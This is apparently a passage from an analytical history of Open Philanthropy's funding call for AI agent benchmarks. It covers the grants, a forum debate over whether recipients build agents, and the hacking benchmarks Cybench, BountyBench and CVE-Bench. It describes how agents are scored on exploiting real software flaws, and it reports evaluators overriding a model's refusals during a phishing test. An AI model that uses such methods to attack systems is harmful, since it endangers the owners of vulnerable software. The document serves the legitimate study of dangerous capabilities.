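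These concessions had a side effect that Open Philanthropy did not mention. A developer who wants to use a benchmark to improve a model needs to run it often and cheaply, with automatic scoring. A test that takes a person an afternoon to grade is poorly suited to comparing a hundred variants of a model. Applicants who took up the concessions would therefore produce tests that were less likely to speed up AI development, but also harder for governments and independent researchers to use.

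### Two existing tests held against the three Cs

Open Philanthropy listed WebArena and the ARC Evals tasks as examples of eligible projects, and warned that some of its examples would be stronger candidates than others. The two tests differ on almost every criterion.

Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *WebArena*, built working copies of an online shop, a discussion forum, a code-sharing site and a system for managing a shop's content. They added tools such as a map and a copy of Wikipedia. To choose the sites, they looked through about 200 examples from their own browsing histories. Kinniment, Sato and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks*, gave four agents the same 12 tasks related to autonomous replication and adaptation.

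| | WebArena | ARC Evals suite |
|---|---|---|
| Number of tasks | 812, from 241 templates | 12 |
| A simple task | Find when the user last bought shampoo | Find a password in a set of files |
| A longer task | Plan a route around Pittsburgh's art museums and save it to a project page | Adapt an existing language model to handle longer texts |
| Grading | Automatic, right or wrong | By a person, in three levels |
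| Result | Best agent 14%, people 78% | Agents completed only the easiest tasks |
| Release | Code, data and websites public | Task descriptions public, agent code withheld |

WebArena measures a narrow skill well. The grading software checks whether the agent achieved the goal, for instance by looking for an order in a shop's database, so the agent can take any route that works. The copied sites never change between runs and have no CAPTCHAs, which makes comparisons fair but removes obstacles that an agent would meet on the open web. The benchmark is a weak measure of impact on the world because its tasks are ordinary browser errands.

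The ARC Evals tasks are much closer to the harm people worry about. Agents used real cloud computing accounts and the live web, while a person intercepted the phishing emails and acted as the victim. Overseers also overrode refusals, about ten of them in one phishing attempt, because they wanted to know what the agent could do, which matches the call's focus on competence.

Kinniment and colleagues chose tasks for the suite that were easier than real self-replication, and were fairly confident that an agent capable of self-replication would solve most or all of them. Failure is therefore evidence that an agent cannot replicate itself, but success would not prove that it can. They warned that better scaffolds or further training could produce more capable agents from the same models, and that their results gave no good assurance about the next generation of models unless somebody also ran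 tests during its training. An expert who followed the call's advice and worried less after a low score would still have to keep checking new agents and models.

WebArena falls short on consequential tasks because none of its tasks would take an expert hours. The hardest ARC Evals tasks were part of the call's standard for what counts as consequential.

WebArena grades each task as right or wrong, but its score is closer to a continuous scale than that implies, because an average over 812 tasks can move in small steps. The tasks are less varied than their number suggests, since Zhou and colleagues made about three from each template, and a model that learns to handle one may handle the others too. The score also has a low ceiling, because it can't rise further once agents can do all the tasks.

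Kinniment and colleagues tried to avoid sudden jumps by choosing tasks with different obstacles, so that one new skill would not let an agent complete them all. But their middle grade, for partial success, is broad. In the task of listing the BBC's ten most-read articles, an agent received that grade whether it retrieved one correct title or nine.

Their account of the phishing attempt also shows a risk in the finer-grained scoring that Open Philanthropy recommended. The agent researched the wrong person online, someone with the same name as the target, and tailored its email to that stranger. Open Philanthropy's summary mentions the research and the "reasonable phishing email" but not the mix-up. A grader who gave points for each subtask might have credited both, although the email was much less likely to fool the real target.

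### Who could apply, and on what terms

An eligible project had to produce a set of tasks in which an agent pursues a goal by interacting with its surroundings, along with baseline results. The surroundings could be a virtual machine, the internet or people. Open Philanthropy excluded tests of a model that only answers a prompt, but a new set of mathematics problems would qualify if the applicant tested an agent on it, such as a model that can write and run code.

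Open Philanthropy excluded projects about agent design. On 28 April 2024, five months after the launch, it explicitly excluded tools for beneficial uses, such as helping doctors, and tests of whether agents refuse harmful requests or hold good values. The webinar slides had already excluded tests of misalignment and of resistance to manipulation. A task could still involve resisting manipulation if the work required it, as trading cryptocurrency online might. Surveys, forecasts and controlled trials belonged to the companion call.

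Grants of $0.3 million to $3 million would run for six months to two years and pay for computing, contractors, offices and a team of one to ten people. Open Philanthropy capped university overheads at 10%. It let companies apply but warned them that grants to for-profit organisations were legally harder to make. Anthropic agreed to give grantees free access to its latest released model. OpenAI would consider higher usage limits and non-standard access but would not subsidise the cost.

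Applicants at first filled in a longer form, which Open Philanthropy replaced in April 2024 with an expression of interest of at most 300 words. Open Philanthropy aimed to reply within two weeks and to finish a full investigation in about six. The money would arrive four to six weeks after approval, because an outside funding partner usually made the payment. There was no deadline, and Open Philanthropy said it would aim to give four weeks' notice before closing. It gave two weeks' notice, announcing on 12 July 2024 that it would stop accepting submissions on 26 July to focus on other priorities.

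### METR and the conflict of interest

Open Philanthropy listed the ARC Evals tasks as an example, with a footnote about METR, the independent successor to ARC Evals. In the footnote, it disclosed that Cotra is married to Christiano and that he no longer works for METR or the Alignment Research Center.

The bar on ARC Evals appears in Ajeya Cotra's post about the survey, and the reason for it was her husband's position at the parent organisation. The footnote contains no rule about who may apply. By the time Open Philanthropy wrote the footnote in its present form, Cotra's husband had left and METR had become separate, so that reason no longer applied. Open Philanthropy did not say in the call whether METR could now seek a grant.

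METR was barred from the funding but still influenced the criteria. Christiano co-wrote the paper by Kinniment and colleagues, and he and Beth Barnes, who led METR, commented on a draft of the call. From April 2024, Open Philanthropy also pointed applicants to METR's example tasks, its software, and its standard format for sharing tasks between research groups. The British government's AI Safety Institute was already using that format, and Open Philanthropy expected most tasks in it to be eligible. Few other groups had comparable experience in 2023, so consulting METR was reasonable.

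### Protections against acceleration

In the paragraph conceding the risk of acceleration, Open Philanthropy linked to Cotra's survey but did not ask applicants to address the risk. Applicants did not have to explain, for example, how they would keep their tasks from being used for training.

The strongest protection was the exclusion of agent design, although the need for baseline agents left a gap in it. Max Nadeau, who helped write the call, said at the webinar that Open Philanthropy generally expected most of the effort to go into measurement rather than raising performance. This expectation set no budget limit for agent design, and it left open what would happen if a team's baseline agent became its most successful product.

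Keeping a benchmark private, which the slides suggested for some cases, might have been the most effective protection. But testing a company's model on a private task usually means sending the task to the company's computers, so secrecy also depends on what the company does with the data.

Neither the call nor the slides contained a rule about when to withhold a benchmark or who would decide. They also did not prohibit developers from training models on the published tasks, or limit what grantees could spend on further training of the models they tested. Applicants did not have to keep a private test set, which is a portion of the tasks that the builders hold back and run themselves on other people's agents. WebArena and the ARC Evals suite were both acceptable examples, although they took opposite approaches to publishing their agents.

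The closest thing to such a rule in the call was a footnote on data contamination, which happens when a model's training data includes a test's questions or answers. Open Philanthropy wrote that a contaminated benchmark would be "quite problematic" but that the call focused less explicitly on this issue than on realism and impact. It was concerned that contamination makes scores misleading. A private test set would have helped with both contamination and acceleration, and Open Philanthropy could have asked for one without giving up any of the three Cs. It may have agreed such terms with individual grantees, but in the public documents it left the decision about release to the benchmark builders.

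## 2024: the grants, and the objection that some went to people who build agents

Open Philanthropy had left the release of each benchmark and most decisions about baseline agents to the people it funded, so the effects of the call depended heavily on who they were. It closed the call on 26 July 2024 and put the total at $25 million. Two weeks earlier, a member of the Effective Altruism Forum had objected that at least two recipients were professors who develop agents.

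### Where the money went

Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures published short descriptions of individual grants, usually giving the amount, project leader and purpose. The 21 grants below total about $20.8 million. Most of the dates come from entries such as Good Ventures' *Princeton University — Software Engineering LLM Benchmark*. The Carnegie Mellon date comes from a third-party database, Longterm Wiki's *Carnegie Mellon University — Benchmark for Web-Based Tasks*. Wu (2024), in *Benchmark*, named the two leaders of the Center for Open Science project and said that researchers at Pennsylvania State, Notre Dame and Old Dominion universities share the work.

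| Field | Recipient | Led by | Sum | Date | Listed by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | Stanford University | Percy Liang | $2,937,000 | July 2024 | Good Ventures |
| Cybersecurity | New York University | Alex Leader, Dan Zhao, He He | $2,077,350 | July 2024 | Good Ventures |
| Cybersecurity | University of Maryland | Yizheng Chen | $1,721,079 | undated | Open Philanthropy |
| Cybersecurity | University of Illinois | Daniel Kang | $800,000 | January 2024 | Good Ventures |
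| Cybersecurity | Straumli | Paul Bricman | $400,000 | undated | Open Philanthropy |
| Cybersecurity | Daniel Kang | Daniel Kang | $265,000 | April 2025 | Good Ventures |
| Biology | FutureHouse | not named | $2,946,250 | March 2024 | Good Ventures |
| Science in general | Center for Open Science | Brian Nosek, Tim Errington | $1,700,000 | July 2024 | Good Ventures |
| Chemistry | University of Jena | Kevin Jablonka | $828,979 | October 2024 | Good Ventures |
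| AI research | Algorithmic Research Group | not named | $1,052,500 | August 2024 | Good Ventures |
| AI research | Stanford University | Tatsunori Hashimoto | $880,000 | undated | Open Philanthropy |
| AI research | Princeton University | Arvind Narayanan | $863,143 | undated | Open Philanthropy |
| AI research | Boston University | Najoung Kim, Sebastian Schuster | $756,396 | July 2024 | Good Ventures |
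| AI research | Matthew Kenney | Matthew Kenney | $397,350 | September 2023 | Open Philanthropy |
| AI research (attacks on defences) | ETH Zürich | Florian Tramèr | $130,000 | undated | Open Philanthropy |
| Software engineering | Princeton University | Karthik Narasimhan | $1,045,620 | May 2024 | Open Philanthropy |
| Software engineering | University of California, Berkeley | Koushik Sen | $739,866 | August 2024 | Good Ventures |
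| Office work | Carnegie Mellon University | Graham Neubig | $547,452 | March 2024 | Open Philanthropy |
| Data science | Cambridge in America | Lorenzo Pacchiardi, José Hernández-Orallo, Lucy Cheke | $517,693 | July 2024 | Good Ventures |
| Forecasting | Forecasting Research Institute | with Jacob Steinhardt's laboratory | $100,000 | undated | Good Ventures |
| Making money | Harmony Intelligence | not named | $54,270 | June 2024 | Good Ventures |

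The 21 grants add up to about $4.2 million less than the announced total. If Open Philanthropy counted only grants made before the call closed, the gap is $7.1 million, because four grants in the table have later dates, and it could be larger because six have no date. Some of the difference may come from amounts that changed afterwards. For example, Good Ventures updated the sum for Harmony Intelligence in June 2025 without giving the earlier figure. The median grant is $800,000, so the gap would equal roughly five to nine more grants of that size.

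Open Philanthropy credits Matthew Kenney's grant to the call it announced on 10 November 2023, but the grant seems to be older. According to Good Ventures, the August 2024 grant to the Algorithmic Research Group followed support in September 2023. The August grant and Kenney's are described in almost the same words, as paying for tests of how far agents can speed up AI research, so the September support was very probably Kenney's grant. Open Philanthropy may have chosen the project before the launch and filed it with the others later, but it gives no explanation. The grant is only 2% of the listed money, but if the date is right, Open Philanthropy was already paying for such a test in the month when replies to Cotra's survey were due.

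Tatsunori Hashimoto's grant raises a different doubt. Open Philanthropy's description of it doesn't mention the call, so the money may have come from elsewhere. The omission is only weak evidence of that, because Good Ventures also leaves the call out of its entry for Boston University, while Open Philanthropy's *Trustees of Boston University — LLM Research Benchmark* mentions it. Hashimoto's project, a large experiment on how well agents generate ideas for machine learning research, also fits the other grants. Without it, the listed total would be $19.9 million.

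Cybersecurity received $8.2 million, or about 40% of the listed money. Another $5.5 million went to tests of scientific research outside AI, and $4.1 million to tests of AI research. Ordinary software, office and data-science work received $2.9 million, and the remaining $0.15 million went to forecasting and moneymaking.

Only about a seventh of the listed money paid for tests of everyday professional work, which is surprising because the call opened by predicting that agents would outperform human professionals at virtually all tasks. Most of the money went to the other two abilities in the call's list of extreme capabilities, large-scale destruction and faster research, though the categories overlap, since security testers and chemists are professionals too. The call also mentioned engineered pathogens, but none of the 21 grants has biological weapons as its stated subject. The closest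 is FutureHouse's grant, for tests of biology research and development.

This balance probably reduced the risk of acceleration compared with a programme devoted to office work. As Uesato had pointed out in the survey, companies have less commercial reason to train a model on dangerous tasks than on useful ones. This reasoning doesn't apply to AI research, where a better score could mean a model is more useful to the people building its successor.

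FutureHouse and Percy Liang's group at Stanford each received a grant within $65,000 of the $3 million maximum, and the five largest grants account for 55% of the listed money. Four grants were below the advertised minimum of $0.3 million. The smallest, $54,270 to Harmony Intelligence, paid for a public benchmark of how well agents make money without human help. Of the listed projects, it was the closest to Mustafa Suleyman's million-dollar test.

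Universities received thirteen of the grants and two thirds of the money. This makes the July objection less surprising, because academics who know how to test agents have often learned how by building them.

### Benchmarks of software, office and data-science work

Four grants funded tests of work that ordinary companies pay for. Open Philanthropy gave Neubig's group at Carnegie Mellon $547,452 for a benchmark of web-based tasks that software engineers, managers and accountants do. Like tests such as WebArena, the benchmark is set in a browser, but it covers these professional tasks instead of shopping and route-planning.

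Some of the three professions are easier to score than others. If an agent matches a month's invoices to payments, a program can check its final figures and give credit for each correct match. If it reassigns a sick colleague's work, several plans may be reasonable, and a program can only check narrower things, such as whether every task has a new owner. A benchmark that includes both kinds of task will tend to measure the accountant's work more accurately than the manager's, unless people grade the results.

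*TheAgentCompany*, a benchmark of LLM agents, has the subtitle *Benchmarking LLM Agents on Consequential Real World Tasks*, which matches the title of the request for proposals except for a missing hyphen. The shared wording suggests a connection, but Open Philanthropy does not name a benchmark in its description of the Carnegie Mellon grant.

Two grants funded software engineering benchmarks. Open Philanthropy described Narasimhan's project at Princeton only as a benchmark of LLM agents in software engineering. According to Good Ventures, Koushik Sen's team at Berkeley would build its benchmark with a framework called Repository2Environment. The name suggests that the framework sets up repositories so their code can run, which is a major part of the work of building such tests. A program can only check an agent's repair if the software runs, and that requires the right version of every library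 it depends on, and sometimes a working database. Preparing one repository by hand can take hours. A tool that does it automatically would let a small team create tasks from hundreds of repositories.

Such a tool would also be useful to a company that trains agents. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and training strengthens the behaviour that scored well, so the developer needs many environments in which software can check the result. A method for turning any repository into a task could supply far more of these than a benchmark of twenty tasks. Whether Sen's framework has helped companies train agents depends on how well it works and who can use it.

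The Cambridge grant, spread over two years, paid for a benchmark of data-science tasks. Many such tasks have a natural quantity to measure, as the call recommended. For example, an agent might have to predict from a hospital's past admissions which patients will return within a month. The benchmark's builders can then compare its predictions with records it has not seen, and the score can rise gradually as the predictions improve.

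But a good score on this task can be misleading. Suppose the records include a field that staff fill in only after a patient returns. An agent that uses this field will predict returns almost perfectly, but a hospital could not use its method on the day a patient goes home. A careful data scientist would remove the field. The careless agent would score higher on a benchmark that scores only the predictions, so a test of professional competence also has to assess how the agent reached its answer.

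In all four projects, people forecasting economic effects and companies hoping to sell agents are interested in much the same abilities. The forum objection concerned two of the projects.

### The objection

On 12 July 2024, the forum user defun (2024) questioned the grants to Narasimhan and Neubig in *Thoughts on these $1M and $500k AI safety grants*. defun's main claim was that both professors were "developing agents (advancing capabilities)", which would make them odd recipients of money meant to reduce the risks from powerful AI.

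The evidence about Narasimhan was his statement on LinkedIn that he aimed to build intelligent agents that learn through experience and language. Neubig also had a commercial interest as a co-founder of All Hands AI, whose main project was OpenDevin, an open-source agent intended to complete software development tasks from start to finish. The company's stated mission was to build tools that help developers produce software faster and better.

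The evidence about Neubig is more serious. Narasimhan's statement describes a research interest, which he could pursue without using a particular grant for it. But Neubig's grant covered software engineering, the work his company's agent was meant to do. A good test would show his colleagues where OpenDevin fails, and a high score on it could help them attract users and investors. If he published the test, it would help their competitors in the same ways.

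The call excluded projects mainly about agent design, such as ReAct, Toolformer and Reflexion, but did not limit an applicant's other work, so neither grant broke its rules. The forum post quoted Max Nadeau's remarks at the webinar and argued that Open Philanthropy had known the grants would fund some agent development.

The objection also applies to larger grants than the two in the post. Open Philanthropy describes Yizheng Chen's project at Maryland as a benchmark of LLMs' cybersecurity abilities. The university's computing institute, UMIACS, described it as an effort to develop both benchmarks and "state-of-the-art LLM agents" that would find, analyse and repair software flaws.

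Chen's agents were for defence, but an agent that can find and analyse flaws without help can do much of what an attacker needs to do. If UMIACS described the plan accurately, the plan is better evidence for the objection than anything in the forum post, because it concerns the funded project itself. However, university publicity may make a baseline agent sound more important than it is.

FutureHouse is a nonprofit whose mission, according to Good Ventures, is to build semi-autonomous AIs that can conduct scientific research. It received the largest listed grant, for tests of how well LLMs do biology research. FutureHouse, Maryland and the two professors together received about $6.3 million, or 30% of the listed money. That total includes only recipients that clearly build agents, judging by public descriptions, and it is the full amount they received, not the amount they spent on agents.

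### Could a grant for testing pay for agents?

One commenter on the post thought someone could do both helpful and harmful work, and that a funder could do good by paying for more of the helpful part. The commenter still saw reasons for suspicion, because the money might subsidise the harmful part, or a willingness to do harmful work might reflect poor judgement that would also spoil the benchmark. The commenter thought both problems were worse when a funder can't tell whether the grantee did the promised work, but considered benchmarks unusually easy to check.

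Inspecting a benchmark can't show whether the grant that funded it also subsidized work on agents. Suppose a laboratory would have spent $300,000 of its own money on a benchmark, and a foundation then gives it $550,000 for the same project. The laboratory can spend the full $550,000 on an excellent benchmark and use its own $300,000 to build agents. The grant would then have added only $250,000 to spending on the benchmark.

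If the laboratory would not have built the benchmark without the grant, the whole $550,000 pays for extra testing. The grant may even slow work on agents, as the commenter also mentioned, because a researcher who spends a year writing tasks for accountants can't spend that year on OpenDevin. Which case applies depends on what Neubig and Narasimhan would have done without the grants, which an outside observer can't easily know.

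Anyone with a published copy of a benchmark can count the tasks, run an agent and look for mistakes in the grading. It takes much longer to find out whether a high score means that an agent could do an accountant's job, which is what Open Philanthropy cared about most. A funder could receive exactly the benchmark it had paid for and learn two years later that the scores had predicted little.

A benchmark builder with an agent to promote has a further conflict of interest. They could easily, even unintentionally, choose tasks that suit their own agent or spend more effort tuning it than tuning competing agents. A funder can reduce the problem by having an independent group write some of the tasks or run the comparison. Open Philanthropy did not require either in the call.

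People who build agents are also less likely to publish a falsely reassuring score from a poor scaffold, which is a good argument for choosing them. Excluding them would have ruled out much of the relevant expertise at the universities that received most of the money. But a baseline good enough to give an accurate score is also good enough for others to copy.

Another commenter asked whether the resulting capabilities would become public or serve only private evaluations such as METR's. Keeping a strong baseline agent private would limit copying but prevent outside researchers from checking its scores. OpenDevin's code was already open, so any improvement added to it would be available to everyone, though users might not be able to tell which grant had paid for the work.

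### Would developers have had a target anyway?

The first commenter also thought "advancing capabilities" was too crude a category for judging the grants. Some work that makes AI more capable might be among the most valuable things people could do, and some among the most harmful, and the short grant descriptions did not show which kind these professors did. The commenter thought it made more sense to ask how good it would be for the benchmarks to exist.

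The commenter accepted Open Philanthropy's main argument that benchmarks could help people understand what was happening in AI. Benchmarks could also do harm by giving developers something to aim at, and this might matter more as AI came closer to having major effects. But developers would otherwise aim at another benchmark of similar quality, so a new one would mostly replace an existing target, while giving people who follow AI progress information they would not otherwise have.

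The argument depends on how good the existing benchmarks are. If Open Philanthropy was right that almost none of them tested difficult professional work, a realistic test of an accountant's work would give developers a target they didn't already have. A new test helps observers more when the existing ones are poor, but it may also help developers more.

Both claims can be true if companies have tests that outsiders can't see. A company that sells an accounting agent can write its own tasks, pay accountants to grade the results and study customer complaints, and it has a strong reason to do so even if no university publishes a benchmark. Governments and academics don't have this information, so they would learn much more from a public test than the company would. A small company without customers or money for graders would gain more from a public test than a large one.

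This defence probably works best for software engineering, where developers of coding agents have obvious commercial reasons to build tests and many can judge the results themselves. It is weaker for work such as accounting, where an AI company has to hire experts and a foundation would be giving their expertise away.

The commenter ended up "mildly-sceptical" for a different reason, expecting most projects of this kind to be rather disappointing. The commenter thought great benchmarks would have justified the grants, and saw something healthy in a funder deciding that the world needed an activity and paying for the most serious attempts at it.

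### Were the sums too high?

The forum user who raised the objection then asked whether the amounts were reasonable. For comparison, Epoch AI, a research organisation, was hiring someone to lead a mathematics benchmark for around $100,000 over six months. The Princeton grant would have paid for about ten such contracts, and the Carnegie Mellon grant for five or six.

The comparison leaves out computing and the rest of the team, which the grants also had to cover. Testing five agents three times each on 100 tasks takes 1,500 runs. These cost $3,000 at $2 each. At $100 each, which the call allowed, they cost $150,000, more than the Epoch AI contract.

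In reply, the commenter thought salaries for the essential work would usually be much lower than the grants. But a foundation can rarely buy such work at that price unless it manages the project itself or someone suitable already wants to do it. The amounts looked normal for academic grants but somewhat high given what the commenter knew. The commenter could imagine Open Philanthropy having information, such as a good prototype, that would make them seem very reasonable.

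The Cambridge grant supports the view that the two sums were within the usual range. It was $517,693 over two years, or about $260,000 a year, for a project with three named leaders. Other grants were much larger. FutureHouse's, also over two years, comes to almost $1.5 million a year, although biology benchmarks may need more specialists.

Another forum commenter judged the grants by whether they would attract people to work on AI safety, and thought funding two excellent academics could make the field more respectable in universities. They considered the roughly $1.5 million probably not well spent if it led to one additional person working on AI safety a year later, and almost certainly well spent if it led to ten. The two grants totaled $1,593,072, or about $160,000 per person if ten people joined.

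Open Philanthropy did not offer the money to recruit researchers, so failing to attract any would not mean the call had failed. It is also hard to decide whom to count. A student who joins Neubig's laboratory to write a benchmark and then takes a job building agents has learned skills useful for both, and could reasonably be counted on either side.

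## 2024 to 2026: the benchmarks of hacking ability

Open Philanthropy spent more of the listed money on tests of hacking than on any other field. The teams that received two of the six cybersecurity grants have published benchmarks and acknowledged the funding. Percy Liang's group at Stanford built Cybench and BountyBench, and Daniel Kang's group at the University of Illinois built CVE-Bench. In all three, an agent is given a computer system with a known weakness, and a program checks whether the agent exploited the weakness or, in part of BountyBench, repaired it.

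### How Cybench scores an agent

*Cybench* (Zhang, Perry and colleagues, 2024) collects 40 professional-level challenges from four capture-the-flag competitions held between 2022 and 2024. In these competitions, teams of security specialists race to break into deliberately flawed systems. Each system hides a secret string of characters, the flag, and a team proves it got in by submitting that string. The challenges cover cryptography, web security, reverse engineering (working out what a finished program does), forensics, exploitation and a miscellaneous group. Earlier public collections drew on contests for school and university students, and an average task in one of them took its creators only 3.5 minutes.

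The agent starts with a short task description, some files, and often the address of a server to attack. It works in Kali Linux, an operating system equipped with security tools, and issues one command at a time. The baseline agent could take at most 15 steps, and its memory held only its instructions and its last three exchanges with the machine. The main score is the percentage of the 40 tasks in which the agent produces the flag, so each task is worth 2.5 percentage points.

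Zhang and colleagues knew that most tasks would be too hard for the agents of 2024, so they broke them into smaller questions, called subtasks. An early question might be where in the files the weakness lies, and the answer to the last is always the flag. Subtasks give two more scores, the share of questions the agent answers correctly and whether it finds the flag with the questions to guide it. In a web-security task with five questions, for example, GPT-4o got only the second question wrong, so it scored 80% on the first measure and 1 on the second.

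The Stanford team measured each challenge's difficulty by how long the first human team took to solve it during the competition. These times ranged from 2 minutes to 24 hours and 54 minutes and were spread fairly evenly on a logarithmic scale. They are more objective than the points organisers assign before a contest, because they come from competitors' results, but they are still a rough guide to working time. The fastest team is quicker than an ordinary specialist, but its time may include work on other challenges. The competitions also attracted different teams, so the same solving time may not indicate the same difficulty in each.

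### The first results

Zhang and colleagues tested eight models. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best, solving 7 of the 40 tasks without guidance (17.5%), followed by GPT-4o with 5. Meta's Llama 3 70B did worst, solving 2. At least one model solved 73% of the tasks that had taken the first human team 11 minutes or less, and no model solved a task that had taken longer. No model solved the hardest task, a cryptography challenge, even when given questions that guided it towards the solution.

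The partial scores gave a different ranking. OpenAI's o1-preview, a model trained to reason at length, solved only 4 whole tasks but answered 46.8% of the subtask questions, more than any other model. Open Philanthropy had hoped a continuous scale would give this kind of result, which showed that models could do much of the intermediate work before they could finish whole tasks. The scores were noisy, though. Claude 3.5 Sonnet found 6 flags with the subtask questions and 7 without them. On 40 tasks, a score near 17.5% has a typical error of about six percentage points, so the gap between the top two models could be due to chance.

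The scaffold also mattered, and its effect depended on the model. When Zhang and colleagues gave each agent three attempts, adding web search or a fuller version of the terminal raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score to 20% but lowered GPT-4o's. The 15-step limit may also explain some of the failures on long tasks. When the Stanford team later adapted the agent for BountyBench, it allowed 50 steps.

### What the money can have caused

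Good Ventures dates the Stanford grant to July 2024, and the Cybench paper appeared in August. A later revision, which includes a model released in September, acknowledges Open Philanthropy's funding. Open Philanthropy's description of the grant mentions the request for proposals, though the paper doesn't.

Work on Cybench almost certainly began before the grant was awarded in July. Its 27 authors had to choose the tasks, write subtasks, prepare a working solution to each task and test the models, most of which must have come before the award. The team may still have relied on the money, because the call had opened the previous November and researchers who expect a grant sometimes begin spending before it is official. The team may also have designed the benchmark to suit the call, whose criteria it fits closely. Or they may have built it for their own reasons, in which case the $2.9 million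 mainly paid for later work.

*NYU CTF Bench*, a public collection of university-level hacking challenges, appeared in June 2024, before both Cybench and the grant to New York University. It came from a different team at the university than the one that received the grant. Without Cybench, outsiders would still have had a public hacking test, but an easier one.

The dates fit much better for CVE-Bench. Kang's grant at Illinois dates from January 2024, and every flaw in the benchmark became public between 1 May and 14 June 2024, so his team must have chosen the tasks after the grant. The paper appeared in March 2025. It credits Open Philanthropy and the Schmidt Sciences Foundation, as well as the US AI Safety Institute for helping to develop the benchmark.

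However, Kang's group was already studying how agents hack. *LLM Agents can Autonomously Hack Websites* (2024) appeared in February, a month after the award. *LLM Agents can Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities* (2024), which Open Philanthropy funded in part, followed two months later. The grant supported this existing research and probably turned some of it towards building a benchmark.

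### BountyBench

In *BountyBench*, the Stanford team (Zhang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) criticised the main weakness of its first benchmark, Cybench. Capture-the-flag challenges are not real-world tasks, even when they contain real flaws. The team instead used bug bounties, which are payments that organisations make to outsiders who report security flaws. The paper came out ten months after the Stanford award and thanks Open Philanthropy, so the grant is a more plausible cause of BountyBench than of Cybench.

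BountyBench contains 25 real software systems and 40 flaws that had earned bounties of $10 to $30,485. Each flaw gives three tasks, for a total of 120:

- In Detect, the agent receives the software without being told what is wrong and must demonstrate a flaw.
- In Exploit, it receives a description of the flaw and must use it.
- In Patch, it must repair the flaw without breaking the software.

A program tests each demonstration of a flaw on the original software and on a repaired version. If the demonstration works only on the original, the agent has almost certainly used that flaw rather than another weakness. A capture-the-flag score shows that the agent got in, but not how.

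With up to three attempts per task, the best agent at detection found 5 of the 40 flaws (12.5%), the best at exploitation succeeded with 27 (67.5%), and two agents repaired 36 (90%). Agents built for programming did much better at repairs than at attacks, while the simpler agents derived from Cybench were about equally good at both. This pattern would be good news for defenders if it held generally, though the scores measure separate tasks, and a defender must repair every important flaw while an attacker needs only one.

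Testers can also adjust a task's difficulty by changing how much information the agent receives. In settings between Detect and Exploit, Zhang and colleagues gave agents either the general type of weakness, or the type and the title of the original report. Scores rose with each hint. When agents score near the maximum with hints, testers can withhold them and keep using the same 40 flaws. This handles saturation better than adding a few very hard tasks, since each new flaw takes up to tens of hours of manual work.

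Zhang and colleagues also counted the bounties that agents would have earned. OpenAI's o3 model, running in the company's programming agent, detected flaws worth $3,720. A dollar figure is easier for a lawmaker to interpret than a percentage, and it comes close to measuring what Open Philanthropy meant by consequential tasks. But the total depends heavily on a few flaws. The largest bounty in the benchmark is more than twice the $14,422 that the most successful agent would have earned from all its repairs. Bounties also reflect what an organisation chose to pay, which may differ greatly from the damage an attacker could do. The researchers put no dollar value on successful attacks.

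All agents together earned $9,700 on Detect, $7,920 of it for flaws that became public after the models' training data ended, so memory can't explain most of those earnings. OpenAI's own agent, running o3, refused 14.1% of the time on safety grounds, so its scores partly measure willingness, which the call had wanted to leave out.

### CVE-Bench

*CVE-Bench* (Zhu, Kellermann and colleagues, 2025), from Kang's group, selected flaws by severity instead of price. It uses 40 flaws in web applications from the American government's public database of vulnerabilities, all rated "critical", or at least 9 out of 10. Rebuilding each vulnerable application and confirming that an attack worked took 5 to 24 hours of work, or 200 to 960 hours for the whole set.

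An agent succeeds if it causes any one of eight kinds of damage, such as making the website unavailable or reading private data. It gets no information about the flaw in the zero-day version of the test, and gets the database's public description in the one-day version. These security terms refer to how long defenders have had to respond.

Zhu and colleagues tested three scaffolds, all running GPT-4o. Given five attempts, the best agents succeeded on 13% of the applications without a description and 25% with one, according to the paper's results and conclusion. The introduction instead gives 13% for the version with a description. It also says that the agent the Stanford team designed for Cybench succeeded on 2.5% of the applications, or one in 40. Zhu and colleagues thought that agent suited contests with a clear target and struggled when it had to explore an application first.

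One of the other agents did better without the description than with it. It had sometimes found an easier flaw than the one the researchers had chosen. This hardly matters to someone worried about attacks, since the application was broken into either way, but it matters a lot for comparing agents, because a score can depend on an easy flaw that nobody meant to include. Zhang and colleagues avoided the problem in BountyBench by testing against repaired software.

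CVE-Bench has the most realistic attacks of the three, but its scale is only weakly continuous. An agent that understands the flaw but fails at the last step scores the same as one that never finds the right page. Cybench gives detailed partial credit, but its tasks are artificial.

### Scores up to 2026

The Cybench scores rose steadily for over a year. Lin, Jones and colleagues (2025) collected most of the figures below from the benchmark's public leaderboard and tested GPT-5 themselves for *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing*. The first row comes from the Cybench paper. All the models used the Cybench agent.

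| Model | Released | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 17.5% |
| o3-mini | January 2025 | 22.5% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | May 2025 | 35% |
| Claude 4 Opus | May 2025 | 38% |
| Claude 4.1 Opus | August 2025 | 38% |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 45.9% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | September 2025 | 55% |

The gradual rise in scores came more from the tasks' wide range of difficulty than from the subtasks, since these scores count only fully completed tasks. Cybench also lasted longer than Cotra's more pessimistic forecast, which was saturation by early 2025. In May 2025, new models still failed more than 60% of the tasks.

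The later scores may be somewhat inflated because newer models may have seen the tasks in training. Zhang and colleagues had chosen recent challenges to avoid this, and nearly half the tasks came out after December 2023, but developers then trained new models on newer data. The competition organisers had published detailed solutions, and the Stanford team released all of its own materials. The paper describes no private set of tasks that could show how much the models had memorised.

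CVE-Bench scores rose faster. According to *CyberEvolver* (2026), a paper on agents that revise their own scaffolds, OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex reached 90% in February 2026, eleven months after the benchmark came out. That score isn't directly comparable with the first paper's 13% and 25%, because it covers only 34 of the 40 tasks and was achieved with a different scaffold. It also comes from the first version of the benchmark, which had validity problems that version 2.0 fixed. Even so, it left little room for a better model to show improvement.

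Cybench probably saturated at about the same time, in early 2026, the year in Cotra's original forecast. Agents had found its tasks easier than CVE-Bench's at the start, and the 55% score in September 2025 left only 18 tasks unsolved. A model that could break into nearly all the web applications in CVE-Bench would probably have solved most of those.

Researchers continued to use Cybench. *How Do LLM Agents Actually Get the Flag?*, published in August 2026, compares six of the strongest models available, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT 5.5, on four "widely used" benchmarks, one of which is Cybench. It examines how agents obtain the flag, which is still a useful question when scores no longer distinguish the models.

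### What a high score meant

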